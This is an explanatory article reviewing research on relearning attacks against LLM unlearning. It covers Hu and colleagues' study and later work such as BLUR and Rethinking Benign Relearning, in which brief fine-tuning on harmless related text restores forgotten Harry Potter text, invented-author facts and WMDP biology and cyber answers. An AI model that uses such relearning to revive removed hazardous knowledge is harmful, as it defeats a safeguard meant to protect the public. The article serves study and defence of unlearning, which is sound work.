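# Shengyuan Hu on relearning attacks that undo LLM unlearning

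## Who Shengyuan Hu is, and what unlearning promised

Developers can train a language model to "forget" chosen material, but a little further training on harmless, loosely related text can bring much of that material back. Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu, Steven Wu and Virginia Smith, all of Carnegie Mellon University, reported this in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (2024).

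Hu, who led the study, came to it from privacy research. In June 2026, Hu's web page listed a PhD from Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, with Smith as adviser, followed by a job as a research scientist at Meta, working mainly on what large models memorize and on synthetic data. Hu had moved to Meta by October 2025, when *PrivacyGuard* listed Hu as a Meta co-author alongside Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025). Much of Hu's earlier work concerned federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data, and the privacy and fairness questions it raises. Hu has also published papers on defending image classifiers against doctored pictures and on the trade-offs of watermarking AI text.

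PrivacyGuard is a tool for auditing a trained model by attacking it, for instance by trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and measuring how well the attack works. The relearning study tests unlearning in much the same way.

### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge or the influence of specific data. Hu and colleagues trace the idea to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. A person can ask a company to delete their records, but deleting the records doesn't change a model already trained on them. Copyright raises a similar problem, since a model that has memorized passages of a novel can reproduce them word for word.

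The third motive is dangerous knowledge. Large language models pick up material from the web and the scientific literature that might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system, and the usual remedy is to train the model to refuse requests for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs*, argued that this training is superficial, because a user who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) can undo it entirely. Unlearning was supposed to do better by targeting the knowledge itself. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune. Hu's result is awkward because unlearning turned out to have the same weakness as refusal training.

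*Rethinking Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses one definition for all three motives, which is to remove the unwanted data's influence and the abilities that go with it while leaving unrelated knowledge alone. In practice the motives call for rather different work, because a deletion request comes with a list of records, but nobody has a list of the documents that make a model good at virology.

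Retraining a model from scratch without certain data is a sure way to remove that data's influence. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain in *BLUR* that this is prohibitively expensive for a large language model, as is the other exact method, which keeps several models trained on separate slices of the data. The developer may also lack the original training data, or be unable to trace a behaviour back to particular documents. Most unlearning work on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, an update that takes little compute and is meant to produce a model like one retrained without the data.

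The ideal way to check the imitation would be to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, but nobody can afford to retrain one. Researchers instead test the unlearned model with questions. Questions from a forget set cover what the model should have lost, and a good result is uninformative text, or a score no better than guessing if the questions are multiple choice. Questions from a retain set cover what it should still know, and the score should stay close to that of the original model. The procedure is reasonable as far as it goes, but it looks only at outputs, so a model that has lost a fact and a model that merely no longer produces it can get the same mark.

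### Three methods and three benchmarks

Three unlearning methods come up repeatedly, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* still used them as its representative set in March 2026.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on a text. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this adjustment on the forget set to increase the error. The method has no built-in stopping point, and researchers usually add a second term that keeps training the model on retain-set text to protect its general abilities.

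Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is adapted from a style of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, and forget-set texts take their place. It minimizes (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability that the current model gives a forget-set text divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant that the researcher sets. At the start, when r is 1, NPO pushes the text's log-probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. As r falls, NPO's push fades towards zero, while gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength.

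Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes a language model's internal representations of text. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a numerical representation of its input to the next. RMU trains the model so that, usually at a single chosen layer, forget-set text produces something like scaled random noise, while retain-set text produces nearly the same representation as before. The later layers then receive little usable information about the subjects in the forget set.

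All three methods adjust parameters until the outputs, or the signals at one layer, look right. None of them finds where a fact is stored and deletes it.

The benchmarks supply material to forget and questions to test whether a model has forgotten it. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Researchers usually unlearn on a collection of documents, such as scientific articles, and then test with the questions. To test whether the model has kept its other knowledge, they often use MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that multiple-choice answers may reveal little about what a model would write when answering freely.

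TOFU is a set of questions and answers about fictional authors generated by a language model. Because the authors are invented, researchers first have to teach a model about them and then try to make it forget some of them. This is artificial, but the model cannot have come across these authors anywhere else, so the experimenter knows where every fact came from.

The remaining benchmark, Who's Harry Potter, began as a single unlearned model. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, by fine-tuning it on altered labels. They used a dictionary to replace names and other distinctive terms with generic ones. For the remaining words, they trained a second copy of the model on the books, saw which predictions had become more likely, and steered the first model away from those. They then had GPT-4, an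 OpenAI model, grade how familiar the first model's completions seemed with the Harry Potter world. The unlearned model's "Familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original's.

### What the earlier relearning tests could not settle

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an unlearned model before Hu's group did. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, they ran a range of tests on the Harry Potter model, one of which was fine-tuning it on excerpts from the first three books to see what knowledge returned. They used 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the full series. The larger run brought the unlearned model's Familiarity score close to that of the original Llama 2, but the score was still lower than that of a Llama 2 trained on the same excerpts.

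The excerpts came from the books the model was supposed to have forgotten, so the result doesn't establish that the knowledge had been in the model all along. A model that reads thousands of sentences of Harry Potter and afterwards seems to know about Harry Potter may have recovered old knowledge, or it may have learned from the new text. Hu and colleagues made this objection, using the three-books test as their example, because the text used for relearning might contain direct answers to the evaluation questions. They raised the same doubt about the test by Tamirisa and colleagues, who had unlearned material from MMLU and then fine-tuned on a public collection of questions and answers.

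The objection does not hit both studies equally hard, in my reading of the logic, since they were after different things.

Tamirisa and colleagues wanted a defence that fine-tuning could not break, so using relearn text that contains the answers only makes their test harder. But such text makes a recovery almost impossible to interpret when the goal is to find out what an unlearned model retains.

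Other results from Lynch and colleagues did hint that the knowledge was still there. Without any fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as the original, and short-answer questions slightly better. Simple classifiers could also pick out the right answers to easy questions from its internal activations as accurately as from the original's. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the Familiarity score made the unlearning method look more effective than it was, because a high score requires a model to use Harry Potter terms and the method trains it to avoid them. But they tested only one model and one unusual method, so they didn't show what fine-tuning does to models unlearned in other ways.

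The difference between recovering knowledge and learning it anew matters in practice. If an attacker can restore dangerous knowledge only by training on documents that already spell it out, then the attacker already had that knowledge, and unlearning has done about as much as anyone could ask. If an encyclopedia-style article on a related subject is enough, the protection is much weaker. It might even fail by accident, when a customer fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose.

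So Hu and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the relearn set, their name for the text used in the further training. They chose material related to the forgotten subject but without the facts needed to answer the questions. As a control for several tasks, they also used the same relearn set to fine-tune a model that had never been taught the target material. If the relearned model can answer and the control model cannot, the relearn set alone does not explain the difference, and something must have survived unlearning.

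### From "targeted" to "benign"

The study went through several versions in less than a year. The first appeared as a preprint in June 2024, and Hu, Fu and colleagues presented it under the same title at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. That version's WMDP experiment covered one base model and one unlearning method, gradient ascent. By the NeurIPS conference later that year, the title had changed to *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, and the abstract had gained two examples, one about public medical articles and one about general information on Harry Potter.

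Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *Unlearning or Obfuscating? Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs via Benign Relearning*, at ICLR 2025, another large conference. It tested more unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, and a second base model on WMDP. The official record lists the same four authors as the preprint. Hu's own page has an older title and adds a fifth author, Pratiksha Thaker, with whom Hu has also written on the weaknesses of unlearning benchmarks.

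"Targeted relearning" and "benign relearning" are names for the same procedure, but they emphasize different parts of it. "Targeted" suggests an attacker who picks text with a particular secret in mind, which is how the researchers built their relearn sets. "Benign" describes the fine-tuning text, which can look innocent to anyone who inspects it. It also fits cases where the person doing the fine-tuning is not an attacker. Other researchers have adopted the newer term, "benign relearning", as the title of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows.

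The other half of the new title reflects a bigger change in the claim. The preprint's abstract said that relearning can reverse the effects of unlearning, a claim about behaviour that an experiment can check directly. The ICLR abstract ends by saying that current approximate methods "simply suppress the model outputs" and do not robustly forget. That is a claim about what remains inside the model, and it needs more support than a few recovered answers.

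## The fine-tuning experiments and what came back

That support comes from experiments on TOFU, Who's Harry Potter and WMDP. In all of them, Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can download them and run the training locally. If not, the attacker may still be able to pay for fine-tuning through an online interface, which companies such as OpenAI and Together AI offer. The attacker doesn't have the full forget set, or the original model, since having that model would make the attack unnecessary.

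The relearn set can be a fragment of the forget set or public writing on the same general subject, but it must not contain answers to the test questions. An attacker can find public writing with a search engine but would need some sort of leak to get a fragment. The public-text results therefore matter more in practice, though the fragment results are easier to interpret.

To measure recovery, Hu and colleagues look for questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They then fine-tune the unlearned model and ask the same questions in the same words. They concede that a filter on prompts would be a simple defence, because the prompt never changes. That would help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filter out.

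### Recovering names from part of the forget set

For TOFU, the researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on facts about the invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of them. The relearn set contained a few pairs about each of the ten and included the title of only one book per author. The researchers then tested whether the relearned model could name the other books.

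For one of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the relearn set mentions his book "Promise by the Seine", and the test prompt gives that title and leaves the model to supply another. The original model correctly gave "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", followed by disconnected short sentences. After 15 steps of relearning (a step is one update of the parameters on a small batch of text), the model produced another wrong title and then text about French cooking. After 30 steps it gave "Le Petit Sultan". After 48 it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of the title it had just been trained on.

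The model is unlikely to have produced "Le Petit Sultan" by chance. Hu and colleagues also scored strictly, counting "The Whispering Heart" as a failure because the other author's title was "The Whisper of Hearts". The success rate may therefore understate how much knowledge survived unlearning.

The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning was shallow. The success rate fell as unlearning went deeper, and extra relearning did not make up for it. Beyond about 40 relearning steps, the rate dropped for every unlearned model in the comparison. This is a problem for an attacker, who has no original model to check against and so cannot tell whether the title from step 30 or the one from step 48 is genuine. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* later handled such peaks by reporting the best score at any step, which is a fair way to find out what a model retains, but an attacker would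 not know which step that was.

The control experiment is the best part of the TOFU work. Hu and colleagues took a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU and fine-tuned it on the relearn set alone. They compared it with a copy that had been trained on all of TOFU and then put through 30 steps of unlearning.

| Fine-tuning steps on the relearn set | Taught TOFU, then unlearned | Never taught TOFU |
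|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 40% | 0% |
| 48 | 30% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 0% |

The test covered ten authors, so 40% presumably means four of them. The sample is small, but the zeros make the result persuasive, because the relearn set evidently does not give the titles away.

One could object that the fresh model had also never seen the other 190 authors or the general style of the dataset. A stricter control would be a model trained on everything except the ten authors and then fine-tuned in the same way. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) use a retrained model of this kind as their reference in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, a study of databases of linked facts. They credit *Rethinking Benign Relearning* with finding that a language model retrained without the invented-author facts regains none of them under harmless fine-tuning.

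In the Harry Potter version of the test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text from the novels, questions and answers, and fan discussions, then used Eldan and Russinovich's altered labels to make it unlearn the material. For the relearn set, they took one of the books and deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". They then asked the model ten quiz questions, all with the answer Hermione Granger.

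The unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After moderate relearning it answered "Hermione Granger", and after four times as much relearning it answered "Dolores Umbridge", a Hogwarts teacher and one of the villains. The attack's success rate again exceeded 70% after shallow unlearning. In a variation, the researchers deleted the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" but left the surnames. The relearned model then gave both friends' full names, matching each first name to the right surname.

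The relearn text does not contain the name "Hermione Granger", so the model cannot have learned it there. But that name is the answer to all ten questions, so a model that gave it in reply to anything about a clever Hogwarts student would get full marks. The result shows that the model recovered the name, but it is weaker evidence that the model recovered ten separate facts about her.

### Reciting a novel after reading about its characters

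The copyright experiment used public information instead of a fragment of the forget set. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized them. They took 15 passages of 80 words from this text, gave the model the first half of each and compared its continuation with the second half. They measured the match with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap of words in the same order on a scale from 0 to 1.

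GPT-4 wrote the relearn set, an overview of Harry, Ron and Hermione that included their birthdays, personalities and wands. It contained no text from the memorized excerpt.

The original model scored 0.84. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.19, and relearning brought it back to 0.78. NPO reduced it to 0.03, and relearning brought it back to 0.72. Scores for three other methods recovered less, ending between 0.44 and 0.53. In one case, the relearned model reproduced the rest of a sentence about letters from Harry's friends word for word. In another, the attack failed because the model did not continue the passage, but it used wording from elsewhere in the excerpt, which is still a sign of memorized text.

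As a control, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 2 on the overview alone. Its score went from 0.145 to 0.141, so training on information about the characters does not by itself help a model recite the book.

That control also gives an idea of how a model that had really forgotten the passages would score. The ordinary Llama 2, which never memorized them, gets about 0.14, presumably because any English story about Harry Potter shares some words with the right continuation. A model retrained without the passages ought to do about as well, so the NPO-unlearned model's score of 0.03 is a sign that unlearning made it produce broken text rather than forget better. In one published example, it mostly repeated the first syllable of "Hedwig", the name of Harry's owl.

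The main reservation is that the researchers themselves trained the model to memorize the text shortly before trying to remove it. Passages a model learned during its original training, among billions of others, might be harder to revive or harder to remove in the first place, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Answers about hazardous subjects

The WMDP benchmark avoids this artificiality because the models had learned the relevant biology and computer security in their ordinary training. Hu and colleagues tested zephyr-7b-beta and Llama-3-8b, two open-weight models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They made the models unlearn the benchmark's biology and cybersecurity documents. They then chose 70 of its multiple-choice questions, 40 on biology and 30 on cybersecurity, and removed the answer options so the models had to write their own answers. GPT-4 scored each answer from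 1 to 10.

To build the relearn set, the researchers picked 15 questions whose answers the unlearned model had lost. They looked for public articles on their subjects and had GPT-4 write general background. At least 55 of the 70 test questions therefore had no background written specifically for them.

They tried five unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, gradient difference, KL minimization and SCRUB. Gradient difference is the version of gradient ascent with extra retain-set training. KL minimization instead adds a penalty when the model's predictions on retain-set text move away from the original model's. SCRUB alternates between pushing predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set. The table gives the average judge scores before and after relearning. In the LoRA runs, unlearning trained a small add-on to the weights instead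 of changing all of them.

| Unlearning method | Zephyr, all weights (original 5.92) | Zephyr, LoRA (original 5.92) | Llama 3, all weights (original 3.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.2 | 1.67 → 5.2 | 2.41 → 4.0 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 → 6.13 | 1.09 → 5.2 | 1.0 → 3.03 |
| KL minimization | 2.19 → 6.14 | not reported | 2.61 → 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 | 1 → 5.08 | 1.38 → 3.47 |
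| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 | not reported | 1.06 → 3.43 |

Relearning raised the score in every case, usually to near the original model's. Deeper unlearning hindered relearning less than it had on TOFU. In their first preprint, Hu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Zephyr for longer, which lowered the unlearned score from 1.67 to 1.16, but relearning still raised it to 4.86. In that preprint, the original model scores 5.38 rather than 5.92, and the relearned models fall somewhat short of both figures.

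Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA unlearning is particularly easy to reverse, but the scores alone don't show this. After gradient ascent or gradient difference, the relearned Zephyr scored higher when unlearning had changed all the weights than when it had used LoRA. With NPO there was little difference. LoRA unlearning may take less training to undo, but that is separate from how far the score recovers.

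Three of the relearned Zephyr models in the all-weights runs scored higher than the original, which is odd if relearning only restores knowledge the model had before unlearning. The background text may have taught the models something useful, or fine-tuning may have made them less cautious. In one published example, about influenza, the original Zephyr partly declined the request but still scored 8. The unlearned model scored 1, and a model relearned on two public articles about ordinary flu scored 8 without declining.

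A more serious complication is that unlearning damaged the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, a set of everyday chat questions that GPT-4 also marks out of ten, the original Zephyr scored 7.33. After unlearning that updated all its weights, it scored between 1.1 and 4.88, depending on the method, and after relearning it scored at least 7.0. Part of the recovery on WMDP might therefore come from the model regaining the ability to write sentences. But in the first preprint, the Zephyr that had dropped to 1.67 on WMDP still scored 7.07 on MT-Bench. Relearning raised its WMDP score to 5.2, while its MT-Bench score slipped to 6.83. Its general ability had hardly changed, so recovering that ability cannot account for the gain of 3.5 points on the hazardous subjects.

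### How far the WMDP scores can be trusted

The TOFU test, the Harry Potter recitation test and a synthetic test with lists of common first names each included a control, which was a fresh model trained only on the relearn set. The WMDP test had no such control. One would be hard to build because it requires a base model that hasn't seen much biology or computer security, and any capable base model has already been trained on a good deal of both.

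The researchers relied on filtering instead. They instructed GPT-4 to leave the answers out of the background text, found that it might not always comply, and added a second pass in which GPT-4 removed any answers it found. This precaution is sensible but weaker than a control. GPT-4 wrote the text, checked it and later marked the answers, so if it misinterpreted a question, the error could pass through all three stages. Background text that never states an answer might also give a model enough information to infer it.

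The judge scores also have limits. Hu and colleagues took their marking instructions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which list accuracy as one of six factors to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge sees no correct answer to compare with. The same paper found that strong models agree with people's preferences among chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. That supports using them to judge everyday chat, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 can catch a plausible mistake in virology. WMDP's multiple-choice questions come with correct answers, which the researchers could have given the judge to check against.

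Some published examples show details that the average leaves out. On a question about the security of smart homes, the relearned model received a 6 for what reads like a general essay on the risks. On a question about engineering poxviruses, it wrote fluently but misunderstood the question and scored 1, while the original model scored 6. On another virology question, the unlearned model scored 8, the same as the original, so there was nothing to recover. Many of the 70 questions concern fairly ordinary topics, such as vaccine design or how a firewall works.

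A rise from 1.27 to 6.2 is good evidence that a model is again giving relevant, detailed answers on subjects it was supposed to have unlearned. It does not show that those answers are correct, let alone that anyone could use them to do harm.

For Llama 3, the researchers chose the base model over the stronger, instruction-trained version because the usual unlearning methods failed to remove the knowledge from the instruction-trained model. They suspected this was because WMDP's documents are academic articles, while the instruction-trained model has had extensive training in answering questions, so unlearning the articles may not carry over to its answers.

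### The partial exception of RMU

Hu and colleagues applied RMU, which scrambles representations at one layer, to Zephyr and used both the original multiple-choice questions and the open questions. RMU held up better than the other methods on one test and did badly on another.

| Zephyr model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Judge score for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 0.309 | 1.89 |
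| After relearning | 0.481 | 2.24 |

Relearning restored more than four-fifths of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but less than a tenth of the lost judge score. Most of the relearned model's written answers were a single token (a word or piece of a word) repeated, much like those of the unlearned model. Written answers recovered substantially only if the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

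The researchers scored multiple choice by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. The relearned model could again favour the right answer in many cases but still be unable to write a readable sentence on the subject. Whether a developer concluded that RMU had withstood the attack would therefore depend on whether they checked only the written answers or only multiple choice.

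## Why harmless text can bring forgotten material back

A relearn set without the answers can't supply them, so they must come from the unlearned model itself. Hu and colleagues look for the reason in what most unlearning methods minimize. For a forget-set text x and a model with parameters w, this forget loss is

L_u(x, w) = (1/|x|) Σ ℓ_u(x_i | x_<i, w)

Here |x| is the length of the text in tokens, x_i is the token at position i, x_<i is everything before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. The term ℓ_u depends on the method. For gradient ascent, it is the log-probability of the correct next token, and for NPO, it compares that probability with the original model's. Either way, a low loss means each token has become unlikely given the tokens before it.

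Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning stops a model from producing a passage but leaves the associations between the passage's parts in place. If later training restores the beginning, the model may be able to supply the rest.

The argument is a hypothesis that, in practice, unlearning updates weaken the link between the two halves of a pair enough to stop the model from producing the second half, without destroying the link. The equation does not prove this, because one of its terms is the probability of the second half given the first, so unlearning works directly against the link.

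### The names experiment

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on lists of common English first names until it could recite them exactly. The forget set was lists of male names with the pair "Anthony Mark" planted at random positions. They then had the model unlearn these lists until it never produced the pair. For the relearn set, they cut each list off at "Anthony", so "Mark" did not appear.

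The test had 100 prompts, each a shuffled list of names with "Anthony" at the end. The table shows how often the pair came back, depending on how many times it appeared in the original training data.

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Every prompt already ends in "Anthony", so relearning must have strengthened the step from "Anthony" to "Mark", not just made the model more likely to say "Anthony". The researchers also measured the model's error on "Mark" after "Anthony". It rose during unlearning, then fell during relearning along with the error on "Anthony", although no relearning text contained "Mark". Presumably the two predictions depend on many of the same parameters.

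Hu and colleagues treat the number of repetitions as a measure of how strongly the two names are correlated. But that number also reflects how thoroughly the model memorized the pair, and the experiment can't separate the two. The zeros in the table don't show that a pair seen once is safe, because the table stops at 17 steps.

This toy experiment can show that a mechanism is possible. The researchers controlled the lists and the cut-off point, and a fresh Llama 2 trained only on the relearn set never gave the pair, so it is hard to dispute that the unlearned model recovered a word it wasn't retrained on. But the experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism restores answers about virology, which a model learns from many differently worded documents and which don't depend on one fixed pair of words.

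Even the Harry Potter test with surnames doesn't fit the explanation well. The explanation concerns what comes next, but the model relearned "Granger" and recovered "Hermione", which normally comes before the surname. Some looser kind of association must be involved.

### Which texts bring the most back

Hu and colleagues also varied the relearn text, both in the names test and on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after gradient ascent.

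| Test | Relearn text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Names: pair recovered | English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| | English female names | 20% |
| | Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| | Gibberish | 9% |
| | None | 0% |
| WMDP: correct answers | Relevant general knowledge in English | 47.8% |
| | Relevant general knowledge in German | 43.8% |
| | Gibberish | 25.1% |
| | None | 24.7% |

The WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% of them right. The unlearned model scored near that level, and training it on gibberish did not change this. Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the text is related to the forget set. The table supports this, but the text can be related in several ways, such as subject, language, vocabulary and format.

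BLUR, their later benchmark, grades relearn texts by relevance. For WMDP, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) used the earlier study's background text as the high grade and general college biology as the medium grade. For Harry Potter, the high grade was a description of Harry and the medium grade was text about wizards and magic. For RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of 200 famous people, the high grade was text about films and celebrities and the medium grade was text about popular car brands. The low grade was always 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like filler text.

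The scores below measure how much of the original model's answer reappears, using a version of ROUGE-L.

| Benchmark and unlearning method | Unlearned | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, gradient ascent | .122 | .310 | .167 | .155 |
| WMDP, NPO | .080 | .261 | .169 | .146 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | .212 | .283 | .261 | .242 |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | .291 | .491 | .348 | .292 |
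| Harry Potter, NPO | .280 | .492 | .334 | .286 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | .183 | .422 | .370 | .300 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | .183 | .286 | .275 | .158 |
| RWKU, NPO | .109 | .247 | .259 | .096 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | .301 | .326 | .309 | .255 |

In BLUR's table, filler text lowered all three RWKU scores, although Hu and colleagues write that relearning raised the score for every dataset and method, even with barely relevant text. More relevant text generally restored more, but after NPO on RWKU, text about cars restored slightly more than the more relevant text about films and celebrities.

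Training on Lorem Ipsum filler raised the score of the Harry Potter model unlearned with SCRUB from .183 to .300, about half the gain from training on text about Harry. Lorem Ipsum contains nothing about wizards, so a shared topic can't explain the gain. The score counts words shared with the original model's answer, and the unlearned model had been writing unusually garbled text, so some of the gain may come from more normal sentences rather than recovered facts.

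### The case for sentence structure

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, Sangyeon Yoon, Hyesoo Hong and colleagues at Yonsei University argue that similar sentence structure drives recovery more than shared subject matter does.

Yoon and colleagues first examine how BLUR compares relearn sets. BLUR trains for one pass through each set, so a larger set gets more updates. A score taken at the end can also miss the peak in recovery. They repeated the experiments for gradient ascent and NPO, giving each set the same number of steps and reporting the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and on Harry Potter the filler did about as well as the other texts.

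This is a good correction, but unequal training can't explain everything. On WMDP, the high- and medium-relevance texts received the same number of steps even in the one-pass comparison. Picking the best step also favours the text with the most erratic results.

Their main experiment uses TOFU's invented authors. They trained a model to forget ten authors, then tested it with questions that give details such as a birthplace and birth date and ask for the author's full name. One relearn set contained other kinds of questions about the same ten authors, so it matched the test in topic but not in form. The other contained requests for the full names of different authors, so it matched only in form.

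Yoon and colleagues measured structural similarity as 1 − d/m, where d is the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other and m is the length of the longer sentence. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. Two grammatical measures gave the same ordering.

Relearning on questions about other authors brought back 20%, 80%, 70% and 70% of the forgotten names after 11, 23, 35 and 47 steps, while questions about the same authors brought back none. This is surprising because those questions contain the names. A model can be trained on where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and still be unable to name him when given his birthplace and birth date.

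But the two sets differ in more than sentence structure. The topic set goes from a name to a fact, while the test and the set about other authors both go from facts to a name. The set about other authors therefore also gives the model practice at the test's task, answering a description with a full name. A fairer comparison would keep the task and direction the same and change only the wording.

To explain the effect, Yoon and colleagues separated the forgotten answers into template words, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, such as the name itself. Unlearning raised the model's error much more on the template words than on the keywords. When they gave the unlearned model the answer up to the name, it produced the right name about 90% of the time, without any relearning. Training on questions about other authors restores the template, which lets the model produce the name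 again.

Yoon and colleagues' finding is closer to the token-association explanation than the dispute suggests. Hu and colleagues say that a model can recover the rest of a passage once it has the beginning again, and Yoon and colleagues have found which beginning unlearning suppresses on TOFU. One difference is that the link between the beginning and the rest still worked on TOFU but not in the names experiment, where the unlearned model failed to complete the name even when the prompt supplied "Anthony".

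### Tests beyond invented authors

Yoon and colleagues then turned to knowledge that models had learned in ordinary training. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter trivia and tested it with ten similarly worded questions. BLUR's high-relevance text had little effect, even though it contains full or partial answers to five of the ten. But trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo's birthday, raised the scores sharply, sometimes above the original model's.

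Scores above the original model's suggest that some of the gain may not be recovered knowledge. This Llama 2 had not had the extra training that teaches a chat model to answer questions, so practice on trivia might improve its answers whether or not it had forgotten anything. Training the original model on the same trivia would help to settle this. BLUR's high-relevance text also overlaps with its test questions. The text includes Harry's birthday and the test includes a question about it, so some of the Harry Potter gain may be new learning rather than recovery.

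On WMDP, the researchers took a few paragraphs about blood-pressure enzymes from the documents to be forgotten. For one relearn set, they kept the sentences but replaced the answers with unrelated words. For another, they wrote nonsense questions and answers in the same form as the test questions. The altered paragraphs restored nearly all the lost performance after about 24 steps, far more than the nonsense questions did. Similarity to the forgotten text therefore mattered, and practice with the test format was not enough. However, the altered paragraphs still name one of the enzymes, so they share some of the forgotten text's topic as well as its structure.

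The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, follows from the template explanation. Before unlearning, GPT-4o rewrites the forget-set questions in many forms, and the researchers discard versions that change the meaning or stay too similar. With no single question pattern to suppress, unlearning affects the names as much as the template. On TOFU, no names came back after 50 steps of this unlearning, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer recovered them. The average score on the retain set, which tests what the model was supposed to keep, also rose from .16 to .31. However, the relearn questions kept their original form, so an attacker who also varied their wording might recover more.

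### What the Japanese and German results add

Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, which is a problem for the simplest version of token association, where relearning "Anthony" is enough to revive "Mark". The surrounding text evidently matters, as the structure account predicts. But lists of female names, which have much the same form as the forgotten lists, recovered the pair only 20% of the time. The text that recovered it every time had both the English setting and the right word.

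The German background text, however, produced more than four-fifths as much gain as the English version, despite different word order and mostly different words. This result would be expected if the subject matters, and is hard to explain by character-by-character similarity.

A defender of the structure account could reply that the German text is still scientific prose. It keeps many names of viruses, proteins and programs, and a language model may represent the two languages similarly. Nobody has used Yoon's methods to measure how similar the German text is to the forget set. The tests also differ, since the names test requires the model to produce a word and the WMDP test only requires it to rank four answers.

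The most useful missing comparison is the same amount of training on ordinary English prose about an unrelated subject. BLUR's text about cars comes closest, and training on it restored almost as much knowledge about famous people as training on text about celebrities did. By Yoon's measure, the two texts are also almost equally similar to the RWKU forget set, at .222 and .225.

The evidence so far suggests that both topic and structure matter, and that their importance depends on what the model had to forget. TOFU's questions follow a few rigid patterns, so restoring a pattern brings back much of the forgotten material. WMDP's scientific articles have no uniform template, so topic seems to matter more for them.

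### Theories of relearning

Several researchers have proposed that relearning happens because forgotten and harmless material depend on the same parameters, an explanation that doesn't require choosing between topic and structure. Fazel and colleagues found a clear case in databases of linked facts, where each person or place has its own row of numbers. Deleting a fact shifts the rows it uses, which also disturbs true facts about the same people or places. Later training repairs those true facts by moving the rows back, which also restores the deleted fact.

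*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result in a small network trained on logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could revive an erased one, and the weights moved almost entirely back along the path they had taken during erasure.

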